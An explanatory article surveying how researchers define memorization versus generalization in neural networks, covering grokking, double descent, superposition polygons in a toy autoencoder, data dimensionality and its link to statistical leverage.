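# Geometric signatures that distinguish memorizing neural networks from generalizing ones

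## What it means for a network to memorize or to generalize

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the known answers for a set of examples, the training set. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. A network can bring its training loss close to zero with a memorizing solution, which stores the individual examples and is usually of little use on new inputs, or with a generalizing solution, which captures structure that the examples share and also works on new inputs. Researchers usually tell the two apart by testing the network on examples outside the training set. Some researchers study whether the geometry of the network itself can also distinguish them, without any test.

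Addition modulo 59 illustrates the difference. It means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracting 59 if the sum reaches 59, so 40 plus 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Suppose a researcher trains a network on 40% of them, about 1,392, and holds back the other 2,089. A lookup table with 1,392 entries gets every training pair right, and so does the addition rule. The rule also gets every held-back pair right. The table has no entries for those pairs, and random guessing would get about 35 of them right, or one in 59.

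Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tables of this kind, with each number given as a symbol without digits or order. The network can learn that 17 comes before 18 only from the equations in which the two symbols occur. Power and colleagues say that training on part of the table and predicting the rest is much like solving a Sudoku.

### Random labels

Outside such clean cases, "memorize" has several meanings. An influential one comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On test images it scored 85.75% after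 training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance for ten classes, after training on random ones. No rule connects a photograph to a random label, so the network must have memorized those labels. It did so with the same training settings and only modestly more training time. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The result undermined a textbook explanation of why networks generalize, which held that the set of functions they can express is too simple to allow memorizing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as an open puzzle why a learning algorithm that can fit a great deal of noise also does well on real data.

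In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) took memorization to mean whatever networks do when trained on noise, and looked for differences from what networks do on real data. In one test, they trained a network from 100 random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, while the noise examples were much more alike in difficulty. If a network stored examples by brute force, all of them should be about equally hard to learn, so they concluded that networks do not simply memorize real data.

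The definition is flawed because a network can memorize its labels and still learn something general about its inputs. Even when the labels are random, the images are real, and Arpit and colleagues found signs that a network trained this way used patterns the images shared. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that training on random labels first can help a network that is then trained on fresh images with true labels.

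### Leaving one example out

Feldman's definition applies to single examples instead of whole networks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks how much a network's success on an example depends on having trained on that very example. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

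The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. For the lookup table modulo 59, the score of any training pair is 1 − 1/59, or about 0.98. For the rule, the score is 1 − 1 = 0, because the rule gets the pair right whether or not it was in the training set. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

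Estimating the score directly for 50,000 examples takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of those from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points.

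Memorization in Feldman's sense differs from overfitting, which is a fault of a whole model. An overfitted model has fitted accidental patterns in the training data and predicts worse on new data as a result. The two are linked, since the average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. But Feldman argues that memorization can still improve test accuracy, because real data have a long tail of rare cases, such as an unusual bird species photographed from an odd angle, and the training set may contain only one example of a given case. If similar cases appear in the test set, memorizing the label helps the network classify them. Memorizing an outlier or a mislabelled example gains nothing, but no algorithm can tell these from useful rare cases given only one example, so the best policy on such data is to memorize both.

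### Reciting text

For language models, memorization usually means reciting training text. A common test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) also uses, gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. Here the model stores the data itself, not just a label. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) distinguish data memorization from label memorization. They measure data memorization in bits, as the information a trained model carries about its training set beyond what it carries about the source of the data. They also note that most notions of memorization in use are informal.

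A model can recite a sequence without having memorized it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do even if it never saw the full sequence. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn to recite a German paragraph perfectly. The German speaker could have guessed much of it, and so relies less on memory.

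Treating every reproduced passage as memorized can overstate memorization considerably. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some that it could not have seen. With endings of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), it reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages. They attribute that share of the apparent memorization to ordinary predictability. A passage can also count as memorized even if the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Llama 3.1 70B gave some 50-token endings from books probabilities near 10⁻²⁷, and these counted as memorized because comparable unseen text got far lower probabilities, though the endings would almost never appear in the model's output.

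Ghosh and colleagues also applied competing definitions to the same training runs. They trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings that occurred at different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The order reversed when they instead compared the model with one that had never trained on the string, so a report of when memorization began needs to state the measure used. Frequent strings share most of their grammar with other strings, so a model can predict them well without training on them, and memorization takes longer to improve on that prediction.

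### Looking up and computing

Researchers who study the mechanisms inside networks say that a network memorizes if it looks answers up and generalizes if it works them out by a rule. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes one such rule for modular addition. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads the answer off the resulting position, as on a clock face. Other networks solve the same task by a qualitatively different method, which the paper calls the Pizza algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks of both kinds and found that, at a more abstract level, they use the same algorithm.

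Lookup often fails on new data, but it can also generalize. The nearest-neighbour method stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest stored one. Arpit and colleagues call it a paradigm of memorization, yet Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu point to theorems that guarantee it generalizes. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a deep network made entirely of lookup tables that generalized on a simple two-class version of handwritten-digit recognition. Storing examples works there because similar images tend to have the same label. It would fail badly on the addition table, because two pairs that share one number and differ in the other never have the same sum.

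### Double descent

Two curves made it urgent to understand what happens inside a network. The older one plots test error against model size. Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve, because small models miss real structure and large ones fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve to larger models and named it "double descent". One of its experiments trained simple two-layer networks of different sizes on 10,000 handwritten digits. As the networks grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 adjustable coefficients, where the network did no better than guessing. This size is the interpolation threshold, at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Beyond it, test error fell again, below the bottom of the U. Models past the threshold all fit the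 training data perfectly, but their test errors differ enormously.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern image and translation networks. They also found it over training time. The test error of a large enough network of fixed size can fall, rise and fall again as training continues, so in some cases "training longer can correct overfitting". More training examples push the threshold towards larger models, and in one translation experiment, 4.5 times as much data made some models worse. The peaks were clearest when the researchers had corrupted some of the labels (15% in their main example). With clean labels, the peak often shrank to a plateau.

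Double descent was observed long before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to an experiment with linear classifiers by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and to theory by Opper and colleagues a year later. Practitioners don't routinely see it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that stopping training early can remove it.

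### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues plotted accuracy on both training and held-back examples against a logarithmic scale of training steps. In their best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the entries in the division table. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-back half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

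The delay depends on the amount of data. With a large share of the table, the two curves rise nearly together. Near the smallest share that works, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50% in one task. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes tested. It is not strictly required, since the million-step run did not use it. For some tables, the network did not generalize. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it fitted its training examples but failed on the rest, even when trained on 95% of the table.

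Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks.

### Points, lengths and surfaces

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is that input's representation, or hidden vector, at that layer. Power and colleagues used transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, in which each representation has 128 numbers and is therefore a point in 128-dimensional space. The 3,481 pairs in the addition table would give a cloud of 3,481 points. Researchers can study the cloud's shape, such as whether pairs with the same answer sit close together or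 whether the points form a ring.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The space has 128 dimensions because the list has 128 entries, but a flat ring of points inside it occupies only two. A direction in the space often represents a property of the input, which researchers call a feature. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it is easiest to see in a toy autoencoder, a tiny network that compresses its input and rebuilds it.

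Geometrically, a network's weights form a single vector. In the transformers of Power and colleagues, it has about 400,000 entries, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). The vector's Euclidean length is the weight norm, which weight decay limits.

Finally, every setting of the weights has a training loss, which can be pictured as the height of a surface over the space of all possible weights. Training moves downhill on this surface. Two networks can both reach the bottom, one in a narrow ravine where a small change in the weights ruins the fit, the other on a broad flat floor. Loss curvature measures how narrow or flat the surface is around a network's weights.

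### What a signature would add

In this literature, a signature is a quantity computed from activations, weights or the loss surface that is supposed to differ between memorizing and generalizing solutions. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) proposed an early one in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*. They measured how far each layer departed from a simple linear map on batches of similar inputs, and found that a large departure in the deep layers indicated memorization. They could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

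A test score is simpler, but good test data may not be available. The comparison by Cooper and colleagues works only if the unseen passages are truly absent from the training set and otherwise resemble the training passages, which is hard to guarantee when the training set is undisclosed. A score also doesn't show how the network solves the task. The Clock and Pizza algorithms can both score perfectly, and so can a lookup if the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Most real networks probably both memorize and generalize, and a single percentage doesn't separate the two.

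The obvious way to test a candidate signature is to train the same network on true labels and on random labels and see whether the quantity differs. But the data differ too, so a quantity that only responds to noisy labels would pass. Grokking keeps the data fixed while test accuracy climbs from chance to nearly 100%, but training time changes, and many properties of a network drift with training time even if they are unrelated to generalization.

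## Features and data points as polygons in a small autoencoder

Some of the clearest pictures of memorization come from a network small enough to draw. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built it to study superposition. This autoencoder compresses a long list of numbers x into a short list h and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

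The input x has n entries, one for each feature, and the hidden vector h has m entries, with m much smaller than n. W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, and Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped. The biases b are n adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i, so when m = 2 each feature is an arrow in the plane.

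Elhage and colleagues used synthetic inputs. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, and can weight some features more heavily than others.

### Why sparse features form polygons

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (sparsity S = 0), it represented the two most important ones as perpendicular vectors and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

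When features are very sparse, most inputs that aren't blank contain only one active feature. If feature i is active with value 1 and all features are equally important, the loss is

(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², with j running over all the other features.

The term on the left is the error in rebuilding feature i itself. The sum is interference, the false signal that feature i causes in the others. The dot product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is positive if the two arrows are less than 90° apart and negative if they are further apart. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so two arrows at an obtuse angle don't interfere with each other, and a slightly negative bias also cancels small positive products. The model therefore gets a low loss by spreading equal features as far apart as it can. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves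 on a sphere. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions doesn't lower the loss.

Features likewise form regular shapes in higher dimensions. With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, they split into small groups that form opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, each group in a subspace perpendicular to the others. Elhage and colleagues write that some of this seems "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The geometry also depends on the features being alike. When they made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

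### Feature dimensionality

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of Wᵢ, and j now runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features show up along the same direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature that the network ignores scores 0.

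In a regular pentagon, five arrows of equal length ℓ point 72° apart. Measured from any one of them, the five lie at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The squared cosines of these angles are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which add up to 2.5. Each arrow's dimensionality is therefore ℓ²/(2.5ℓ²) = 2/5, whatever its length, and the five dimensionalities add up to the two dimensions available. For any regular polygon with k corners (three or more), the squared cosines add up to k/2, so each corner has dimensionality 2/k.

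### A limited training set

Elhage and colleagues drew fresh inputs throughout training, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 features with a sparsity of 0.999, so an example has about ten active features, and they rescaled every example to length 1. Most of their experiments used two hidden dimensions.

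The autoencoder experiments were meant to show what overfitting looks like inside a network. A language model that recites a passage could in principle dedicate one neuron to recognizing it, but this would be a very inefficient use of neurons. Superposition could reduce the number needed by letting memorized passages share neurons, since two passages never occur at the same moment and so can't interfere.

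With few examples, the columns of W were a messy scatter. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vectors of the training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, the points formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples in the way that Elhage's networks stored features. Henighan and colleagues carried the measure over as well, and define the data dimensionality of training example i as

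D_Xᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is the unit-length version of hᵢ and j runs over all training examples. In a polygon of T examples, each should get 2/T, and the measured values matched this for small training sets.

### How a circle can hold many examples

Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network can memorize any number of perpendicular examples of length 1 in this way. The calculation below, which is not theirs, follows from the model's equations and shows what this memorization requires.

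Suppose that no two of the T examples share an active feature, and that W sends them to T evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r. Feed in example i. At a feature that belongs to this example and has value v there, the network computes r²v + b and has to return v, which fixes the bias at b = −(r² − 1)v. Now take a feature that belongs to a neighbouring example, with value v in that example. The network computes r²cos(2π/T)v + b and has to return zero, so the result must not be positive. Putting in the bias gives r²cos(2π/T) ≤ r² − 1, or

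r² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(2π/T))

Examples further round the circle have smaller cosines, so a bias that sets the outputs for the nearest neighbours to zero also sets theirs to zero. The smallest W that works has norm r√T, and the biases have norm (r² − 1)√T.

| Examples T | Smallest r² | Norm of W | Norm of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 13 |
| 30 | 46 | 37 | 245 |
| 100 | 507 | 225 | 5,060 |

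As the corners crowd together, telling neighbours apart takes ever larger weights and biases. The required r² grows roughly as T²/20.

The measured norms match the calculation only while the dataset is small. Henighan and colleagues found that the lengths of the hidden vectors peaked at around T = 30 and then fell quickly, and that the norms of W and b followed the same trend. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication they published with their paper, also found that the norm of the biases started below that of the weights and overtook it as the dataset grew. The calculation predicts this too, with the crossing at about T = 7.

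Past the peak, the radius shrinks, whereas exact recall would require it to grow, so the larger polygons probably hold only approximate copies. One likely cause is that some examples begin to share active features. Any two examples share one with a probability of about 1%, so about four of the 435 pairs among thirty examples overlap. Training may also have been too short. The learning rates over the whole run add up to about 25, which is roughly the most that AdamW, the training method, can change any single parameter, and at T = 30 the largest biases already need to be around −22. This is only an estimate, and it would better explain the radius levelling off than shrinking.

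A polygon of features can't grow in the same way, because a feature varies in size from one input to the next while the bias stays fixed. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out the best pentagon for inputs with exactly one active feature, which has arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. A feature with value 1 comes out as 1.09, while one with value 0.2 comes out as zero. Exact recall of fixed-size examples at the corners of a pentagon would take a radius of 1.20 and a bias factor of −0.45. With features of varying size, a bias that strong would set even more of the weak values to zero.

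Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero and training can settle or linger. For more than eight features, they conjecture that a polygon containing all the features is a critical point only if their number is a multiple of four. But *Alternative Models of Superposition*, which describes a later variant of the toy model, reports no clear limit on how many perpendicular inputs of fixed size fit around the circle.

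### From data points to features

As Henighan and colleagues enlarged the training set, the hidden vectors of the examples continued to form a polygon until roughly T = 700. Both plots then became disordered, and neither features nor examples had a large share of the space. From about T = 5,000, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network barely represented the other 9,995. The dimensionality of each of the five was noticeably below 2/5, probably because the many tiny contributions of the other features add up in its denominator. The hidden vectors of the examples also formed a pentagon, since hardly any example contains more than one of the five features.

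As the training set grew, test loss rose to a clear bump at the transition and then fell, when averaged over four training sets of each size. This is double descent in the amount of data. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to the compression, since two numbers can't represent 10,000 features without some error. Wrong labels, which sharpened the peaks in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, can't be the cause because the targets are exact copies of the inputs.

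They then varied the number of hidden dimensions along with T and again found regions where more data or a larger network made the test loss worse, so the bump isn't specific to two hidden dimensions. With four hidden dimensions, lowering the weight decay enlarged the bump, and raising it to 1.0 removed the bump. Longer training also made the bump larger.

Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. Jermyn gives the loss in the original's middle regime as about 1.01, which is slightly worse than always outputting zeros. The improvement in the feature regime must also be tiny, because five features out of 10,000 hold on average 0.05% of an example's squared length. The two-dimensional network does switch to a solution that generalizes to new data, but that solution covers very little of the task.

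In the online discussion *Paper Superposition Memorization and Double Descent*, one reader questioned whether the polygon of examples counts as memorization. When there are fewer examples than features, "one feature per example" explains the data as well as the true 10,000 features do, and with fewer features. The training set doesn't determine which description will hold for new data. A co-author of the paper replied that only the feature solution beats chance on test data in this setup, but conceded that data from other sources could look the same in a small sample and generalize differently. The geometry shows what the network has stored, but whether that generalizes depends on where new inputs come from.

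Data dimensionality also has limits as a signature. In a network that only memorizes, it equals 2/T, where T is the number of training examples. It therefore falls from 0.4 with five examples to 0.004 with 500, and a low value means little unless T is known. In the disordered middle regime, where test loss is worst, both examples and features have low dimensionality. Henighan's co-author Chris Olah proposed a variant, maximal data dimensionality, for more realistic networks. It compares examples within a single network.

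### What sets the point of the switch

Jermyn's replication showed the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. The disorder began at about T = 100 instead of 700, and the feature pentagon appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those two points, the test loss reached 5,000, which requires output vectors about 70 times as long as the inputs. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could find the cause of the discrepancy. Henighan and colleagues suspected some difference in the training settings, but cared more that the transition exists than where it occurs. Because the pentagon's appearance shifted fourfold between two apparently identical setups, dataset size alone may be an unreliable guide to a network's regime.

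Jermyn then tested two explanations that Henighan and colleagues had suggested for the switch to features. The first was that the polygon of examples fails because weight decay prevents the weights it needs. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen with fewer examples, but varying the weight decay did not move it. The second was that each feature must appear several times, alongside different features, before the network can distinguish it from the examples that contain it. A feature appears on average T(1 − S) times in a training set. When Jermyn varied the sparsity and plotted the results against this number, the networks all switched at about the same point, when each feature had appeared roughly ten times. The onsets at 5,000 and 20,000 examples correspond to five and twenty appearances. The curves lined up less well with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought the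 number of appearances was probably not the full explanation.

Weight decay can therefore flatten the bump in test loss without moving the point at which the network switches from representing data points to representing features. A researcher who watched only the test loss would miss this switch in a network with strong weight decay.

### Repeated examples

Jermyn also tested repeated examples, since real datasets contain duplicates. In a training set of 30,000 examples, large enough for the network to learn features, one example appeared five times. The network represented that example as a corner alongside four ordinary features and suppressed the fifth feature. Each additional example that was repeated displaced another feature. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the features it would otherwise have learned.

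A rough argument estimates how many copies of an example are needed before storing it lowers the loss more than storing a feature. Let N be the number of features, A the typical size of an active one, R the number of copies, T the size of the training set, and S the sparsity. A feature appears T(1 − S) times, so storing it lowers the loss by about AT(1 − S). The repeated example has about N(1 − S) active features, so storing it lowers the loss by about RNA(1 − S). The sparsity cancels out, and storing the example lowers the loss more if R is larger than T/N, up to a constant. In Jermyn's experiments, with N = 10,000 and N = 1,000, the boundary was at about R = 0.4T/N when T/N was large. At small T/N, the networks needed more than T/N copies. By the fitted rule, an example in a training set of 100,000 built from 1,000 features would need about 40 copies.

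Jermyn counted a network as having memorized the repeated example if that example's dimensionality was in the top 0.1% of all examples. This test uses data dimensionality to detect memorization, but Jermyn already knew which example to check. The data were noisy near the boundary. Some networks memorized the repeated example and then lost it later in training. With no repeated examples and T = 10,000, some networks briefly learned features but lost them by the end of training, the reverse of grokking.

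Henighan's team considered this mixed case more important than double descent itself. In the online discussion, one team member called double descent "the cherry on the cake" and described the repeated examples as a model of a practical situation, in which a network has a normal way of working plus a few special cases that rarely become active. The stored example's corner is easy to see in two dimensions, but in a large network researchers would have to distinguish the stored example from an unusual combination of ordinary features. The same team member expected this to require solving superposition in general.

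### Less favourable conditions

Henighan and colleagues say they chose the setup to give the most extreme version of the effect. Networks treat examples as features most clearly when the examples are perpendicular and similar in length. High sparsity makes the examples nearly perpendicular because they rarely overlap, and rescaling makes their lengths equal. The large number of features avoids the trivial case in which an example is a single feature. Real data lack these properties. For example, photographs of dogs share most of their features, and so do sentences in the same language.

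Getting the polygons also took careful tuning. Henighan and colleagues used 50,000 updates, each computed on the whole training set, with a learning rate that rose slowly and then fell to zero. All of this seemed to matter. In some experiments they trained several networks from different starting points and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Some networks with small training sets still ended up with their examples on two circles of different radii, with a wide gap where the circles met. Elhage and colleagues had also found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than those with three, and had kept the best of several runs. Selecting by training loss doesn't favour good test results, but it means the published polygons represent the best-trained networks rather than typical runs. With more than three hidden dimensions, most of this sensitivity disappeared.

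Marius Hobbhahn tested the result in more settings in another of the comments published by Henighan and colleagues. With a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, Hobbhahn found very similar arrangements and the same double descent. The double descent occurred at training sets a tenth the size, as expected from Jermyn's count of appearances. Hobbhahn also found it after adding a ReLU between the two layers and after changing the loss, and concluded that it occurs fairly regularly.

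The shapes were less consistent across activation functions and losses. A ReLU on the hidden layer sets negative values to zero, so the biases have to shift the circle of points into the positive quadrant, and the part that doesn't fit is bent into a horseshoe. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the input weights in one memorizing network formed a square and the hidden vectors a kind of rosette. That network fitted all 500 of its training examples and got none of the test examples right. In other networks trained with cross-entropy and little weight decay, the hidden vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, so a test for evenly spread vectors would not have detected that these networks had memorized their training data perfectly.

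### Later work on the toy model

Polygons with different numbers of corners compete with one another, and Chen and colleagues showed that the amount of data can decide the outcome. They studied six features in two dimensions using singular learning theory, which describes how probable each region of weight space is after n training samples. The most probable region is the one that minimizes approximately

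nL + λ log n + a constant

where L is the loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how many directions in weight space the solution pins down. The pentagon leaves one feature out, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. The hexagon stores all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. With few samples, the simpler pentagon is more probable. With many, the loss term dominates and the hexagon takes over. The theory puts the change at around 600 samples, and Chen and colleagues saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled the weights at random in proportion to their probability.

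In ordinary training, they saw networks move from squares to pentagons but never from pentagons to hexagons. Training can evidently get stuck in a shape that the amount of data no longer favours. But each of their inputs contains a single feature, so storing examples is nearly the same as storing features. Their theory explains how more data can select a more complex arrangement of features, but it doesn't explain the switch from storing examples to storing features.

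The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two qualifications to the original account. First, Elhage and colleagues' diagrams of when superposition occurs show the solutions that training reached, which need not be the best ones. Second, in the simplest case, two features in one dimension with no biases, Tom McGrath found a regime missing from the original analysis, in which dense and important features merge into one direction instead of taking opposite ones. The survey also describes a result by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) for a related model, in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much rare large values dominate a quantity. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally plus or minus 1 has a kurtosis above 3 when it is active less than a third of the time.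 A stored example is active on only one input in T, which is about as sparse as a feature can be.

How much a network uses superposition depends on the training method as well as the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) slightly modified the toy model and controlled the amount of superposition by changing only the weight decay. Negative weight decay, which pushes the feature vectors towards length 1, increased superposition. The networks were trained on new data at every step and had nothing to memorize, so heavy superposition by itself does not indicate memorization.

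*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory closer to real systems. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and Zhang and colleagues analysed a two-layer autoencoder that removes noise in a single step. If it has at least as many hidden units as training examples, one of its solutions stores each example, rescaled, as a column of the weights. A training image then activates essentially one hidden unit, which makes a "spiky" representation. With far more examples than hidden units, the columns capture the main directions in which the data vary, and an image activates many units moderately. When they trained such a network on 5 photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights, whereas training on 10,000 produced weights that showed general patterns. They also proved that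 duplicated images can have their own columns while the rest of the network generalizes, much as in Jermyn's experiments.

This is memorization without superposition, with one unit per example instead of thirty examples in two dimensions. The proof has strict conditions, including that any two stored examples lie more than 90° apart, which is possible for at most d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space. Zhang and colleagues report that similar results hold more generally, and the prediction carried over to large image generators. They measured spikiness by the standard deviation of the activations and used it to distinguish memorized from new images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. In a test with 500 images of each kind, the method scored 0.987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and caught 96% of the memorized images at a false alarm rate of 1%. The toy networks of Henighan and colleagues would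 look quite different under this measure, since a point on a circle can use both dimensions equally and still be a stored example.

Tools for finding features can memorize examples that the network under study did not. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) studied transcoders, simplified networks trained to imitate one layer of a larger network and expose its features. The layer computed absolute values and had memorized nothing. Olah made one input, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, account for 5% of the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to that input and reproduced it, so someone inspecting the transcoder could have wrongly concluded that the layer had memorized an example. Such features appeared when the input was repeated often enough and the training method rewarded using few features at a time.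 Penalizing differences in how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input removed the false feature but left some of the genuine ones slightly distorted.

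## How much of a representation one example has to itself

Data dimensionality works well for the toy autoencoder, where each stored example has its own direction and overlaps little with the rest. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, a memorized example would probably activate ordinary features too. An odd 7 might activate a direction that no other image uses, along with features for the strokes it shares with every other 7. Data dimensionality uses the 7's whole hidden vector to compare it with other examples, so the shared features would dominate and the score would be low.

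Maximal data dimensionality, Olah's variant in the comments on the paper by Henighan and colleagues, avoids this. It considers every direction v and keeps the one along which the example has the largest share:

D*ᵢ = sup over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example i, j runs over all training examples including i, and "sup" means the highest value the ratio can reach. D* lies between 0 and 1 because the numerator is one of the terms in the denominator. Setting v = hᵢ gives ordinary data dimensionality, so D* is never smaller than that. Computing D* requires only the hidden vectors of the training examples. Olah saw this as the main attraction, since the data points are known even though nobody knows the features of a real network.

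Data dimensionality and D* can differ widely. Take nine examples at (1, 0) and a tenth at (1, 0.01). The tenth has a data dimensionality of about 0.10, roughly what it would have if all ten points were identical. Its D* is 1, because the other nine have no component along (0, 1).

### Leverage

No search over directions is necessary. Let M = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, a square grid of numbers with one row and one column per hidden unit. The denominator is then vᵀMv. If M has an inverse, substitute u = M^½v, and the ratio becomes

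(u · M^(−½)hᵢ)² / ‖u‖²

This is the squared length of the shadow that the vector M^(−½)hᵢ casts on the direction u. The shadow is longest when u points the same way as the vector, and its squared length is then that of the vector itself:

D*ᵢ = hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ

The best direction is v = M⁻¹hᵢ. If the hidden vectors don't span the whole space, M has no inverse, and the pseudo-inverse M⁺ replaces M⁻¹. M⁺ inverts M within the span of the hidden vectors and maps any vector orthogonal to that span to zero.

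Statisticians call this quantity leverage. *Conditioning of Leverage Scores and Computation by QR Decomposition* (2014) traces it to Hoaglin and Welsch, who introduced it in 1978 to detect outliers in regression. *Computation and Applications of Euclidean and Normed Representations of Massive Data* (2026) states that the link to the best direction is well known, as is the fact that the leverages of all examples add up to the rank, the number of dimensions that the vectors span.

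Three examples with hidden vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) illustrate both facts. M has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 1/2 and 1 on the diagonal. The scores are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2. The two identical examples share one dimension, and the third has one to itself. When T points form a regular polygon, each point has a D* of 2/T, which equals its data dimensionality.

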